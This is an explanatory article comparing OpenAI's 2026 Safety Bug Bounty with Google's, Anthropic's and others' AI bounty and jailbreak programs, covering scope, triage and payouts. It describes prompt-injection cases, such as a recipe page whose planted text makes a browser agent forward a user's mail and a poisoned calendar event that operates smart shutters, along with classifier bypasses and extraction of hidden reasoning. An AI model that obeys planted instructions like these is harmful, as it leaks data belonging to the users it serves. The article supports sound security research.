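# OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty compared with other AI developers' safety and jailbreak bounties

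## Bug bounties and why AI companies first left model behavior out

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products under published rules. Software companies have long run bounties for flaws that let intruders into a system. When OpenAI and Google extended bounties to their AI products in 2023, they paid for similar flaws, such as those that leaked private data or let someone tamper with other people's accounts, but not for prompts that got a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

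On March 25, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a public program with a wider purpose, the Safety Bug Bounty. The program invited reports of serious misuse and safety problems, including ones that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A non-vulnerability harm comes from how an AI product behaves, or from how people misuse it, without a failure in the system's security.

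OpenAI also runs private bounties, open only to applicants it accepts, for getting its models to give out dangerous biological information. Anthropic pays for similar attacks on its Claude models, and Google has a bounty for flaws in AI products. All of these programs adapt a procedure that software companies developed for a different kind of flaw.

### From report to payment

A bug bounty starts with a scope, which sets out the products and kinds of flaw it pays for. The same page usually tells outsiders how to behave. OpenAI publishes its rules for security researchers on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Researchers must use only their own accounts, and if they come upon someone else's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete all copies. In return, OpenAI offers safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or take legal action against researchers who test in good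 faith under the rules.

Suppose a researcher shops at an online store that runs a bug bounty and notices that the web address of her invoice ends in a number. She places an order from a second account and finds that she can open its invoice from her first account by changing the number. She sends the steps to the store. Staff then triage the report, which means doing a first check of whether it is real, new, in scope and serious, and deciding which team should handle it. They repeat her steps and see the invoice. Nobody has reported the flaw before, and it exposes every customer's address, so they rate it as serious and pass it to the team that runs the billing pages. An engineer adds the missing check that whoever requests an invoice owns it. The researcher tries again and gets an error message, and the store pays her.

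OpenAI handles security reports in much the same way. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, according to its policy on CVE numbers (CVE is a public catalogue of known software flaws). Its security team then confirms the flaw and assesses its impact and severity. Both sides keep the details confidential until a fix or a sufficient stopgap is in place, and then agree on when to disclose them. On Bugcrowd, OpenAI promises credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability if the report "leads to a code or configuration change".

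The usefulness of a bug report depends largely on the researcher's demonstration. When OpenAI raised its security payouts in the fall of 2026, it added a bonus for high-quality reports. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company said that a reliable proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of the flaw, helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. An engineer who cannot reproduce the failure has little to fix and cannot tell whether a fix worked.

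### Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and injected instructions

The invoice flaw is a security vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data by reading what should be private, changing what should stay fixed, or stopping the system from working. ChatGPT had such a flaw in March 2023. SC Media reported that OpenAI temporarily shut the service down after users found they could see other people's chat titles.

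A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The user has a valid account, types into the ordinary text box and receives text. No data leaks and no server fails, although the text itself may be dangerous. Most jailbreaks are narrow. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the help page for its current private program, describes narrow jailbreaks as dependent on the particular question or context, and universal ones as techniques that work across a wide range of prompts. Nobody can try a technique on every possible question, so in practice "universal" means that one method works across a fixed test set. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

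A jailbreaker usually has to get past more than the model's training to refuse. Many products also have classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block forbidden content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers miss some harmful requests. They also block some harmless ones, partly because Anthropic deliberately sets them to stop requests that are probably benign.

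Other attacks came with agents, AI products that act for their users, for example by browsing, sending messages or running code. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so they read much text that their users did not write. In a third-party prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message to take over another person's agent. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the day's mail, and one message might contain instructions that lead the agent to send private files to a stranger. The victim is the user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker. Prompt injection is therefore much easier to fit into a security program, since an outsider is getting at data or accounts that belong to someone else.

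Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Companies do it with their own staff and contractors, and a bounty pays other people to do more of it. Anthropic used the term for its first test of Constitutional Classifiers, which challenged independent jailbreakers to break the system under experimental conditions.

### The 2023 exclusion

OpenAI announced its first bounty on April 11, 2023. OpenAI (2023) invited "the global community of security researchers, ethical hackers, and technology enthusiasts" to take part, and offered from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. According to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, OpenAI wanted help with cloud resources, plugins and connections to outside services, but left out its language models.

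OpenAI explained on its Bugcrowd page that model safety problems were a poor match for a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and addressing them often takes substantial research and a broader approach. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the passage at the launch, so this reasoning was part of the program from the start. OpenAI allowed one exception, for prompts or responses that also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope.

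A 2024 version of the page listed the exclusions under a warning in capital letters not to skim. It ruled out jailbreaks, getting the model to say bad things, and getting it to explain how to do bad things or to write malicious code, as well as hallucinations, including cases in which the model only pretends to be a computer running code. Researchers could still report model problems through a separate form, without pay, and OpenAI extended safe harbor to that work. OpenAI also said it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

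The number of possible reports may also have mattered. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could produce an objectionable answer, and each report would have taken triage staff time to review. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but Melissa Bischoping, a security researcher at Tanium, made a similar point in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). She said that limits on scope often help a company triage and follow up on every bug it receives. Although the program excluded jailbreaks, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told The Record that the first response was "noisy" and drew in many people who would not normally join a bounty. More than 4,500 researchers signed up. By mid-June 2023 the program had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each.

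Ellis attributed the low count to OpenAI having few internet-facing systems, compared with an old carmaker that had accumulated systems over decades of acquisitions. The program continued to reward reports of security vulnerabilities, the kind of flaw it covered, and had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Three assumptions about a bug

OpenAI's reason depends on an assumption about what bugs are like, and the invoice flaw fits it exactly. Anyone could reproduce the flaw by following the researcher's steps, one team owned the billing pages, and adding a single check fixed the flaw for every customer at once. Model behavior differs on all three points, though more on some than on others.

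Reproducing the reported behavior is the smallest of the problems. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. The company may also have changed the model between the report and the check. But a triager can run the prompt twenty times and count the successes. OpenAI's 2026 program does roughly this for agents, with a minimum success rate for prompt injections. The extra work of repeated testing and the need to choose a threshold are manageable for a bounty program.

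It is less clear who is responsible for fixing model behavior. Bischoping said in 2023 that malicious code from ChatGPT was not usually a specific bug, and was more of a problem with the trained model. There is no single faulty line of code to fix, because the answer depends on the training data, later training to refuse, any instructions the product adds, and the classifiers around the model. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and after-the-fact monitoring as separate layers. When a jailbreak gets through, several teams could each have stopped it. In a prompt injection, part of the chain may belong to another company, such as the one that runs the mail service or the MCP connection. A developer can settle responsibility within its own company by appointing one team to receive every such report, so the difficulty lies more in how a company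 organizes itself than in the models.

Bug bounties assume that a single fix resolves a reported flaw, and this is the assumption that fails for model behavior. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, but trained a new classifier against it anyway. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The store's invoice check had no such side effect, since customers could still open their own invoices. A fix for one jailbreak technique may also fail to stop another. Anthropic wrote in its post about the incident that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that software vulnerabilities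 are generally easier to find and patch.

OpenAI's 2023 reason was sound on this point, but the Fable 5 episode also counts against it. One report led to one identifiable change less than three weeks after the US government restricted access to the model over the finding, and Anthropic could measure how well the change worked. Engineers can retrain a classifier without retraining the main model, so a jailbreak report can now lead to something fairly close to a patch. A report can also be useful when the flaw is hard to fix. OpenAI itself told people in 2023 that reports sent through the proper form helped its researchers improve the model. OpenAI's argument supports triaging model behavior reports separately and using a different test of success for them, but it gives much less support to paying nothing.

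### The programs since 2023

The exclusion lasted in security programs. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced Google's bounty for generative AI in October 2023, and the criteria Google (2023) published that month put jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope. OpenAI's CVE policy of November 2025 still excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

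Payment for reports about model behavior has mostly developed in separate, private programs. Anthropic was already running an invitation-only bounty for model safety issues through HackerOne, a bounty platform, when it extended the program to universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that month that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic's existing program made that claim slightly too strong. Anthropic later ran a bounty on an updated version of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

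OpenAI started with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and repeated the exercise for later models in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the series into a continuing private program (OpenAI, 2026). Google had moved its AI reports into a dedicated program in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

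The last entry in the table is a contest to jailbreak models from several leading developers, run by the security company Gray Swan rather than by a developer (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The table gives the month each program was announced, except for the GPT-5 bounty, where it gives the month applications opened.

| Program | Developer or organizer | Month | Public or private |
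| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug Bounty Program (now Security Bug Bounty) | OpenAI | April 2023 | Public |
| Vulnerability Rewards Program, extended to generative AI | Google | October 2023 | Public |
| Model safety bug bounty, extended to universal jailbreaks | Anthropic | August 2024 | Private |
| Constitutional Classifiers demo | Anthropic | February 2025 | Public |
| Bounty on updated classifiers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Anthropic | May 2025 | Private |
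| Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Anthropic | Ongoing, launch undated | Private |
| Agent bio bug bounty | OpenAI | July 2025 | Private |
| GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty | OpenAI | August 2025 | Private |
| AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Google | October 2025 | Public |
| Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI | March 2026 | Public |
| GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty | OpenAI | April 2026 | Private |
| Cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Not specified |
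| Bio Bounty Program (continuing) | OpenAI | July 2026 | Private |
| Arena contest, relaunched | Gray Swan | October 2026 | Public |

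## What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts and refuses

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways to bypass the controls on user accounts. The program keeps much of OpenAI's 2023 exclusion, and most jailbreaks remain outside its scope. A separate clause lets OpenAI reward other reports case by case.

The categories come from OpenAI's announcement of March 25, 2026, and the working rules are on Bugcrowd. Those rules match the security bounty's, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists the conditions for every report. The problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, researchers must be able to reproduce it consistently, and an attacker must be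 able to abuse it to cause material harm. There must also be a clear set of steps that would fix or reduce it. OpenAI does not define material harm in the announcement, which leaves its triage staff considerable discretion.

### Agents

The agent category is the most detailed, and its main clause covers third-party prompt injection. A researcher must show that an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent at least half the time, causing it to do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information.

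The announcement names OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT Agent, and extends the clause to similar products. According to SecurityWeek, the longer list on Bugcrowd covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, the web-browsing agent Operator, Connectors (which link ChatGPT to outside services) and other ChatGPT tools. All of them act on the user's behalf or read data with the user's access rights. An attacker who controls such an agent can open the user's mail without a password, because the agent already has access.

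OpenAI also accepts reports of flaws in Connectors and MCP links. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn described these as flaws that let someone trick, misconfigure or bypass the links and cause real-world harm, for example by reading data without authorization or acting under another person's account. These flaws can be difficult to test because another company often runs one end of the connection, and OpenAI requires researchers to obey that company's terms of service. A mail provider that forbids automated probing could therefore prevent researchers from testing its connector in practice, even if the flaw were on OpenAI's side.

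Two further clauses do not depend on injected text. One covers an agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale. OpenAI gives no example, but an agent that registers thousands of accounts seems to fit. Such an action harms OpenAI first, and the agent's user may be directing it.

The other covers any potentially harmful agent action that OpenAI has not listed, as long as the report shows plausible and material harm. Researchers must argue that the harm is plausible because they are not allowed to cause it. ITPro reported that they must use their own test accounts as the victims and must not endanger real accounts. For example, a researcher can show an agent giving away the contents of a test account and argue that it would do the same with a real one.

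This catch-all fits poorly with the general conditions on Bugcrowd, which require a flaw that an attacker can abuse. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the only copy of her business records. The announcement's wording covers this case because an agent caused material harm, but there is no attacker. A researcher who found a way to make someone else's agent delete files would be reporting a different problem. It is therefore doubtful that accidents by agents are in scope.

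### Proprietary information and account controls

The second category covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and a developer may hide that text from users. The researcher must get the model to reveal it. A screenshot alone proves little, because a model can also make up text that looks like hidden reasoning. In its 2024 security rules, OpenAI excluded cases in which the model only pretended to give away secrets, and classed them as hallucinations. Triage staff presumably have to compare the output with the company's own records, which the researcher cannot see. OpenAI names no products in this category. These leaks most directly harm OpenAI itself.

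OpenAI pays for prompts that draw out a model's hidden reasoning, even though they are hard to tell apart from jailbreaks, since in both cases the model gives a user text it should have withheld. They are not obviously easier to fix, either. OpenAI said in 2023 that it left model behavior out because such problems are hard to fix, but that cannot be the only reason for the scope it chose in 2026.

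Under account and platform integrity, OpenAI accepts reports of ways to defeat its checks against automated use, falsify the signals it uses to decide how far to trust an account, or keep using the service despite a restriction or ban. Quinn also lists flaws that let someone get around rate limits, which cap how much an account can do in a given time, or create accounts in bulk. The researcher has to show that a control fails, but the announcement does not require her to show what a banned user would do after getting back in. OpenAI bears the immediate harm, and other people may suffer later, for example if a banned fraudster returns to write more scam messages.

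### Routing and the case-by-case clause

The safety and security teams both triage reports, and may move a report from one program to the other depending on its scope and ownership. OpenAI does not explain "ownership", but it presumably means which team is responsible for the faulty part. The announcement explicitly assigns flaws that let users reach features or data beyond their permissions to the security program, but Quinn lists the same kind of flaw among those that the safety program rewards. The announcement is the better guide, and a report sent to the wrong program should still reach the right one.

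Prompt injection is harder to classify as a safety or security issue. If an agent obeys a planted message and sends out its user's tax return, the breach of confidentiality makes the leak a security matter, but it results from model behavior, which OpenAI's CVE policy excludes. One workable way to divide such cases is by the cause of the leak. If the model simply followed the planted text, the safety team is the natural owner. If a connector failed to check whose files it was opening, the security team should handle it, because that is a missing permission check like the one in the online store's invoices. Some attacks will succeed only if both failures occur.

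OpenAI may reward reports outside the three categories, case by case, if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI's 2023 reason for excluding model safety also used the word "discrete". It applied that test to model safety as a whole then, but now applies it to each report and can accept harm to a user in place of the effect on security it used to require.

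Suppose that ChatGPT gives a helpline number to users who mention suicide, and that in one country the number is out of service. Nobody has broken into anything and no agent is involved. Under the 2023 rules, this was a problem with the content of a response and earned no reward. Under the 2026 clause, the error has a direct path to harm because a person in danger could call the number and reach no one, and OpenAI can fix it by changing the number. But there is still no attacker, so OpenAI would have to relax the general condition on Bugcrowd to pay for the report. A complaint that ChatGPT handles distressed users coldly would fail in any case, because OpenAI's rules, as ITPro quotes them, rule out rewards for "general product improvements".

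Accounts of the program differ on whether the researcher must propose the fix. ITPro says only that a fix must exist, while SecurityWeek and Quinn both describe reports that include one. Outside researchers can't see the training data or the classifiers, so they can mostly suggest changes to the product around the model, such as a confirmation step before an agent sends email. If OpenAI requires researchers to propose the fix, the program will favor flaws that such changes can fix over flaws in the model.

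OpenAI keeps discretion over whether and how much to pay, according to SecurityWeek. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. It says OpenAI might be narrowing what counts to save money, but that the systems are more likely to be mostly robust already. The lack of published decisions is a nuisance in any bounty, but it is worse under a case-by-case clause, because past decisions would be the best evidence of what the clause means.

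### Whether every jailbreak is out of scope

The announcement's two sentences on jailbreaks do not quite agree. In one, OpenAI states that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program" and points researchers to its private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. In the other, it excludes general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI would not need to exclude these jailbreaks separately if all jailbreaks were already out of scope.

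On a strict reading, the program excludes all jailbreaks, and the remark about rude language is meant to discourage trivial reports. The wording of the flat exclusion and the existence of private programs for serious jailbreaks both support this reading. The rules inherited from the security program may support it too. The 2024 version barred jailbreaks outright, and if that ban was still in force in 2026, it would apply to the safety program too.

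On a more permissive reading, jailbreaks fall outside the three listed categories, but OpenAI can accept one with a demonstrable impact under the case-by-case clause. The order of the sentences supports this reading, because the exclusion of harmless bypasses comes directly after that clause and looks like a limit on it. SecurityWeek also reports that OpenAI accepts flaws that let people bypass its protections against abuse. A model's refusal to answer is arguably one of those protections, but the examples Quinn gives, rate limits and bulk account creation, suggest that OpenAI had account controls in mind.

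The Bugcrowd conditions apply under both readings, which makes the choice between them less important. Even a jailbreak with a serious impact must have a clear set of steps to fix it, and most don't. One exception would be a fault in one version of the ChatGPT app that causes the service to skip its output classifier. Users of that version could get answers that everyone else is refused, and OpenAI could fix the problem by switching the check back on. That is a design or implementation flaw in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI would have good reason to pay for it. A cleverly worded prompt that gets past the model's training fits that description much less well. The most sensible interpretation is that OpenAI excludes such prompts but can still reward faults in the systems around the model. However, a researcher with a serious jailbreak could not count on being paid, because the flat exclusion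 gives OpenAI easy grounds to refuse.

### Six invented reports

A researcher publishes a web page that contains a cake recipe and some planted instructions. From a test account, she asks the agent in the Atlas browser to summarize the recipe. In 14 of 20 attempts, the agent opens the account's email and forwards a message to an address she controls. This is clearly in scope because the instructions come from a third party, the agent leaks private data, and the attack works 70% of the time. She owns both the account and the address, so her test puts no real user at risk.

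If the same page works in only 3 of 20 attempts, the report does not qualify, even though an attacker who could draw thousands of agents to the page would still find many victims. No other clause covers the report. The catch-all for agents applies only to harmful actions that OpenAI has not already listed, and the case-by-case clause is also limited to issues outside the listed categories. The researcher's best option is to make the attack more reliable and then report it, although it is slightly odd for a safety program to encourage this.

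A third researcher deliberately gets ChatGPT to insult him, and no one else sees the insults. OpenAI will not pay for this under either reading of the jailbreak rule, because the company gives rude language as an example of what it does not want.

A jailbreak that produces dangerous biological instructions is probably still out of scope, even though the possible harm is grave and a search engine may not turn up the same material. The flat exclusion applies, and OpenAI names biological risk as a subject for its private programs. The case-by-case clause is also a poor fit because it concerns harm to users, and here the user is the potential attacker and the victims would be other people. The researcher should apply to the private biology bounty, which pays mainly for universal jailbreaks. If his method works for only one question, he may have found something dangerous that OpenAI doesn't clearly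 offer to pay for.

In the next example, a researcher finds that changing one setting on her suspended test account restores her access while the suspension is still in force. Her report qualifies more easily than any of the others because OpenAI explicitly lists evasion of suspensions, she can repeat the steps at will, and an engineer can fix the flaw. If the change had also unlocked paid features that her account never had, OpenAI might send that part of the report to its security team.

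The last report concerns a man who talks to ChatGPT for hours each night. Over several months, the chatbot encourages him to rely on it and see less of his friends, and his sister sends OpenAI the conversations. The harm may be worse than anything in the recipe attack, but the report fits the rules poorly. It involves no agent action and no attacker, and the damage built up over hundreds of conversations, so no single flaw led directly to the harm. The remedy would be to change how the model behaves toward lonely people, which OpenAI would probably class as a general product improvement. The sister would have a better case if she identified a specific feature that OpenAI could remove in a day, such as a notification that urges users to come back after they have said goodbye. Even then, acceptance would depend on the case-by-case clause and on OpenAI's willingness to consider a report that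 involves no attacker.

### Whom the scope protects

Two of the three categories cover harm that affects OpenAI first. A critic could fairly object that much of a program named for safety covers the company's secrets and account rules, while the sister's report earns nothing. The clause about disallowed actions on OpenAI's website strengthens that objection.

The objection is weakest against the account controls. Banning accounts is one of OpenAI's main responses to misuse. ITPro has reported that the company is clamping down on ChatGPT accounts used to spread malware, but closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another within minutes. Bulk account creation also lets someone testing jailbreaks keep replacing accounts as OpenAI detects them. A way to evade bans is therefore a safety problem, even if using it doesn't immediately harm anyone outside the company.

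Leaked reasoning can also help people misuse models. Hidden reasoning may show how a model weighs a doubtful request, which someone could use to reword the request until it succeeds. Another developer could train on the leaked text and build a capable model without the safeguards. But the clause applies to proprietary information, so a leak that matters only to OpenAI's competitors would meet the announcement's wording. If misuse had been the main concern, OpenAI could have limited the clause to information that helps people defeat safeguards. The critic is therefore largely right about this category. The material harm requirement on Bugcrowd may narrow the clause somewhat, but a commercial loss could count as material harm too.

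Counting categories overstates the case, however. Only the agent category names products, and its main clause protects users from strangers. The more serious gap is for people who only talk to the chatbot. If a conversation harms them, they have only the case-by-case clause, whereas a listed clause covers users whose mail an agent leaks.

### Changes since March 2026

OpenAI has since changed its biology and security bounties, but it has made no evident change to the scope it announced for the Safety Bug Bounty in March. It can, however, edit the Bugcrowd page without an announcement. On July 9, 2026, it made the biology bounty a continuing program with rolling applications, so a researcher with a biology jailbreak no longer has to wait for the next campaign. It still listed the Safety Bug Bounty as a separate program. On November 2, OpenAI raised the bounties in its Security Bug Bounty,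 according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pogorelec's report on the raise describes short-term campaigns for newly launched features and mentions no change to the safety program.

In November, OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its security rewards for medium, high and critical findings. The highest safety reward that SecurityWeek reported in March was $7,500. A researcher whose report could fit either program, such as a prompt injection that also exposes a missing permission check, now has a stronger reason to want the security team to handle it.

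## How Google and other developers treat harms that are not vulnerabilities

Google was paying for reports of some harms that are not vulnerabilities well before OpenAI opened its safety program. It pays when an attacker uses an AI product against someone else, but not when a user gets a model to produce bad content in their own session. Microsoft and Meta follow much the same rule in their public bounties. A few companies pay for reports of bad model behavior in itself, mostly by invitation.

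### Google's abuse program and the 2023 criteria

Google first handled reports about generative AI through its bounty program for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a vulnerability, which needs a fix, an abuse risk is often part of how a useful feature works, so Google keeps the feature and limits the misuse. For example, if an app shows people which of their contacts have joined, a spammer could use that feature to build a large database of users. A cap on lookups would make this much harder.

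Google also distinguishes a technique for abuse from a single instance of it. It would reward a report of a method for posting fake Google Maps reviews that escapes detection and shifts a business's rating, but not a report that one business seems to have fake reviews. The bounty already covered harms that are not vulnerabilities, and Google did not require the kind of direct fix that OpenAI had in mind in 2023.

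The AI criteria followed in October 2023, a few months after Google and other companies made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. Google called the expanded bounty one of the most important steps it had taken to carry them out. The criteria covered five kinds of attack, and for most of them, eligibility depended on the effect on a victim. A prompt injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets in it. It also qualified if it corrupted a tool whose answers were used to make decisions that directly affected users. Hidden triggers in a model and poisoned training data qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

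The other kinds of attack had similar limits. Researchers could earn a reward for getting a model to repeat its training data only if the data was sensitive and not public. They could report altered inputs that fooled a model if they reliably defeated a security control. For model theft, researchers had to extract the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model.

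Google excluded copyright complaints, as well as jailbreaks, hallucinations and factual errors in a user's own session. It pointed to separate reporting channels for these. It also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online. OpenAI's 2026 rules contain a similar exclusion.

In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's bounties as a whole. AI reports within the bounty's scope were therefore about as useful as ordinary ones, but the rate doesn't measure how useful jailbreak reports would have been, because Google had told researchers that it would not pay for them.

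### The dedicated program of 2025

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from the abuse program to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers products such as Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google counts an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it. A flaw in Gemini's login page would presumably belong in another Google bounty.

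Google gives the highest priority to rogue actions, attacks that change a victim's account or data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions an earlier flaw of this kind, in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. Theft of sensitive data, such as getting an assistant to give away a user's private emails without her approval, has a similar priority.

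According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the phishing category covers web code that an attacker inserts into a Google-branded site and that other users continue to see. Getting Gemini to write a fraudulent email would therefore not qualify. The page must also lack the warning that marks user-generated content, and Google must find the attack convincing.

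Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal a model's complete, confidential parameters, and of lasting manipulation of the context another person's AI works in. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives the example of a calendar invitation that later leads the victim's AI to do things she did not intend. Context manipulation overlaps with rogue actions. The difference seems to be that a rogue action changes the victim's account or data, while context manipulation changes what her assistant does later.

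The remaining categories resemble ordinary security flaws. They include bypassing access controls to reach less sensitive data, unauthorized use of features on Google's servers, and persistent denial of service, which stops the product from working for other users. Google may reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion.

SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that Google's program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The exclusion cannot apply to every prompt injection, because the calendar attack is one and the program covers it. Google excludes direct prompt injection, in which a user types the overriding instructions into his own session. Alignment issues arise when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, with or without an attacker. A report about the agent in the previous section that deleted a user's only copy of her records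 would therefore be a poor fit for Google's program too.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but its staff struggled to decide whether two jailbreaks were the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which could make it infeasible to stop them all.

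They also found AI reports in general hard to reproduce. When triage staff cannot reproduce a problem, they do not know whether the researcher was wrong, they are making a mistake, or the problem occurs only about once in a hundred attempts. Even a clear video of the bad behavior sometimes isn't enough.

Most of these difficulties also apply to attacks that Google pays for. An attacker can word the instructions in a calendar invitation in countless ways, and two researchers can submit versions that differ by a sentence. Google still accepts these reports, which differ from the attacks it doesn't pay for because a planted instruction has a victim. Engineers can also often protect the victim without making the model immune to bad instructions, for example by having the assistant ask before it opens the shutters.

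That reason is weakest for the most dangerous jailbreaks, such as those that produce instructions for biological weapons, because the potential victims are not the users. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. Google's Maps example supports paying for them, because a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on many questions is more like an undetectable way to post fake reviews than a complaint about one business.

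In 2025 Google said more generally that a reward program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Google asks people to report such issues through the feedback function in each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records details such as the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behavior and plan long-term training that changes the whole model.

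The feedback function addresses a real need, since Brown and Jaycox had said that Google lacked a safe way to collect such data. But collecting better data doesn't justify leaving reports unpaid. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers enter a short command in the chat to get the conversation's ID, which they include in their bounty report. Google could ask researchers for something similar.

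Researchers had repeatedly asked Google to include jailbreaks in its bug bounty. In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox announced a plan to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws. Google hoped to learn how to rate the impact of jailbreaks and recognize duplicates, which would have addressed two of its three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn did not mention the grants when they announced the new program ten months later, and jailbreaks remained out of scope.

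### Google and OpenAI category by category

The table compares Google's AI program with OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. "Not listed" means the company does not name the flaw in that program, although it may pay for reports of it under a discretionary clause or in another bounty.

| Kind of report | Google's AI program | OpenAI's safety program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text hijacks another person's agent | Pays | Pays if the attack works at least half the time |
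| Theft of a model's parameters | Pays if they are complete and confidential | Not named, but could count as proprietary information |
| Leak of proprietary information about reasoning | Not listed | Pays |
| Phishing through the company's own site | Pays if lasting and convincing | Not listed |
| Evasion of bans or checks against automated use | Not listed | Pays |
| Persistent denial of service against other users | Pays | Not listed |
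| Agent performs disallowed actions on the company's site at scale | Not listed | Pays |
| Jailbreak in the user's own session | Excluded | Excluded, with possible case-by-case exceptions |

Google and OpenAI agree most closely on hijacked agents, but they may treat unreliable attacks differently. Google's 2023 criteria set no minimum success rate for prompt injections. The recipe page from the previous section, which hijacked an agent in 3 of 20 attempts, would have failed OpenAI's test, but Google might have accepted it if triage staff had repeated the attack until it worked.

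The apparent difference in how the companies treat account integrity comes partly from how each divides its programs. Someone can evade a ban without using a language model, so the flaw would not meet Google's definition of an AI issue, but it might qualify under Google's abuse program as a way around a protection against misuse at scale. OpenAI has no separate abuse bounty and put account controls in its safety program. Similarly, inserting web code into a page is a conventional security flaw, and a researcher who did this on an OpenAI site would naturally report it to the company's security bounty.

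The companies differ more over leaked reasoning. OpenAI names reasoning as something it wants to protect. Google's nearest category in 2023 was extracting a system prompt, the initial instructions that a product gives its model, and Google paid for that only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft does not count system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. Both OpenAI and Google use their bounties to protect their own property, but an attack must steal an entire model to qualify under Google's rules, while a passage of text may be enough for OpenAI.

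### Other developers

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their rules for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of eleven policy entries, while model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers or other means, was in scope in nine of ten. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in ten entries and out of scope in twelve.

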